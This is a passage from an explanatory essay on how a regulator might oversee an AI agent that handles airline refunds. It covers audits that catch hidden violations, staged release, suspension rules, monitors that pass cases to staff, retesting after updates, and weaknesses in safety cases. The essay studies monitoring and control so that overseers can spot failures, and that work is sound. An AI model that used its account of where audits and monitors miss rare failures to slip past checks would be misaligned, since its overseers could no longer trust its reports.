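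A badly designed threshold can discourage measurement. If any detectable increase in danger counted as intolerable, a company that tested carefully would be more likely to fail than one that didn't. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* therefore recommends that small increases lead to closer investigation rather than an automatic ban.

Independent audits can deter false reports, but random checks often miss rare violations. Suppose a company reports one violation in 20,000 tasks and hides nine others. An auditor who reads 1,000 records at random has only a 37% chance of finding any of the nine. Matching every payment in the bank's records with a customer's confirmation would be more effective, and a simple program could do it for all 20,000 tasks. The auditor could also check complaints. Both methods require data from outside the company's own reports,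 so the regulator should secure access to that data before the agent goes into use.

### Approving an agent in stages

The agent with one violation in 20,000 tasks could complete the other 38,300 that Wald's rule requires in a limited release, with refunds capped at $50 and staff checking them afterwards. Even if its true violation rate were at the upper bound of 2.4 per 10,000, the airline would expect about nine violations, costing less than $500 in total. If no violations occurred, the regulator could raise the cap.

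The low cap also limits what the airline learns. An agent that handles $50 refunds well may still fail on $5,000 group bookings, which are more complicated. Each stage therefore needs tests of the tasks it adds.

Ziosi and colleagues describe similar options for advanced models, such as gradual release, restricted access and access only through the developer's servers. A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but it can't take back a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) after publishing them. Staged release does little about the developer's internal use of a model. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their newest models internally first, and that outsiders know little about how companies decide to do this.

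After approval, the regulator needs a rule for suspending the agent. If the agent handles 10,000 tasks a day, the airline could suspend it whenever it makes five or more serious violations in one day. An agent with a violation rate at half the limit would trigger this rule by chance about once in 16 years. If an update raised the rate to 20 per 10,000, the agent would almost certainly be suspended on the first day. But an agent at twice the limit would run for about 19 days on average before being suspended. The rule catches sudden failures quickly but small increases slowly, so the airline would also need to check monthly totals. The rule also takes effect only after several customers have been harmed.

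The airline can also monitor the conditions in which the agent works. Levy and Perl suggest that when a vehicle encounters conditions its certificate doesn't cover, such as extreme weather, a monitor could switch it to the safest available manoeuvre. The airline's monitor could similarly pass the customer to a member of staff. This works for conditions that a program can recognise, such as a new currency, but not for an unfamiliar kind of fraud that looks like an ordinary request.

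Levy and Perl would require a new certificate, based on the same limit and conditions, after any material update. One retesting pattern that Lee and colleagues propose includes an argument that the new version shows no statistically significant decline from the old one. On its own, this test would be much too lenient for rare failures. If the old version made one serious violation in 20,000 tasks and the new version made six, the difference would not be significant at the usual 5% level. The test effectively requires the regulator to prove that the update made the agent worse, whereas an upper-bound rule would require the developer to show that the new version met the limit.

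A safety case can bring these kinds of evidence together. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes it as a way for a developer to show that its product stays within a regulator's maximum risk. The airline might claim that its agent makes at most one serious unauthorised transaction per 10,000 tasks. To support this, it could argue that a separate program blocks unconfirmed payments, that the agent describes refunds correctly, that the test customers resemble real ones, and that staff notice violations. The regulator could examine each of these four claims separately. If all four were necessary and independent, and the regulator was 95% confident in each, its confidence in the whole argument would be only about 81%.

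Some arguments in safety cases are much weaker than others. Lee and colleagues give the example of a developer that states that its system follows the company's safety framework and that no system following it poses an unacceptable risk. If the company also wrote the framework, the developer is assuming most of what it needs to prove. A regulator could reject such an argument unless other evidence showed that the framework worked.

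Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes this quickly. A safety case cannot rule out unknown risks, and a well-organised document may make people too confident. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) supports safety cases but accepts that nobody can yet build a full one for models significantly more advanced than today's. The regulator could make the airline's permit depend on the assumptions in its safety case. If the airline claimed that group bookings were at most 1% of requests, it would have to count them and would lose the permit if they reached 2%.
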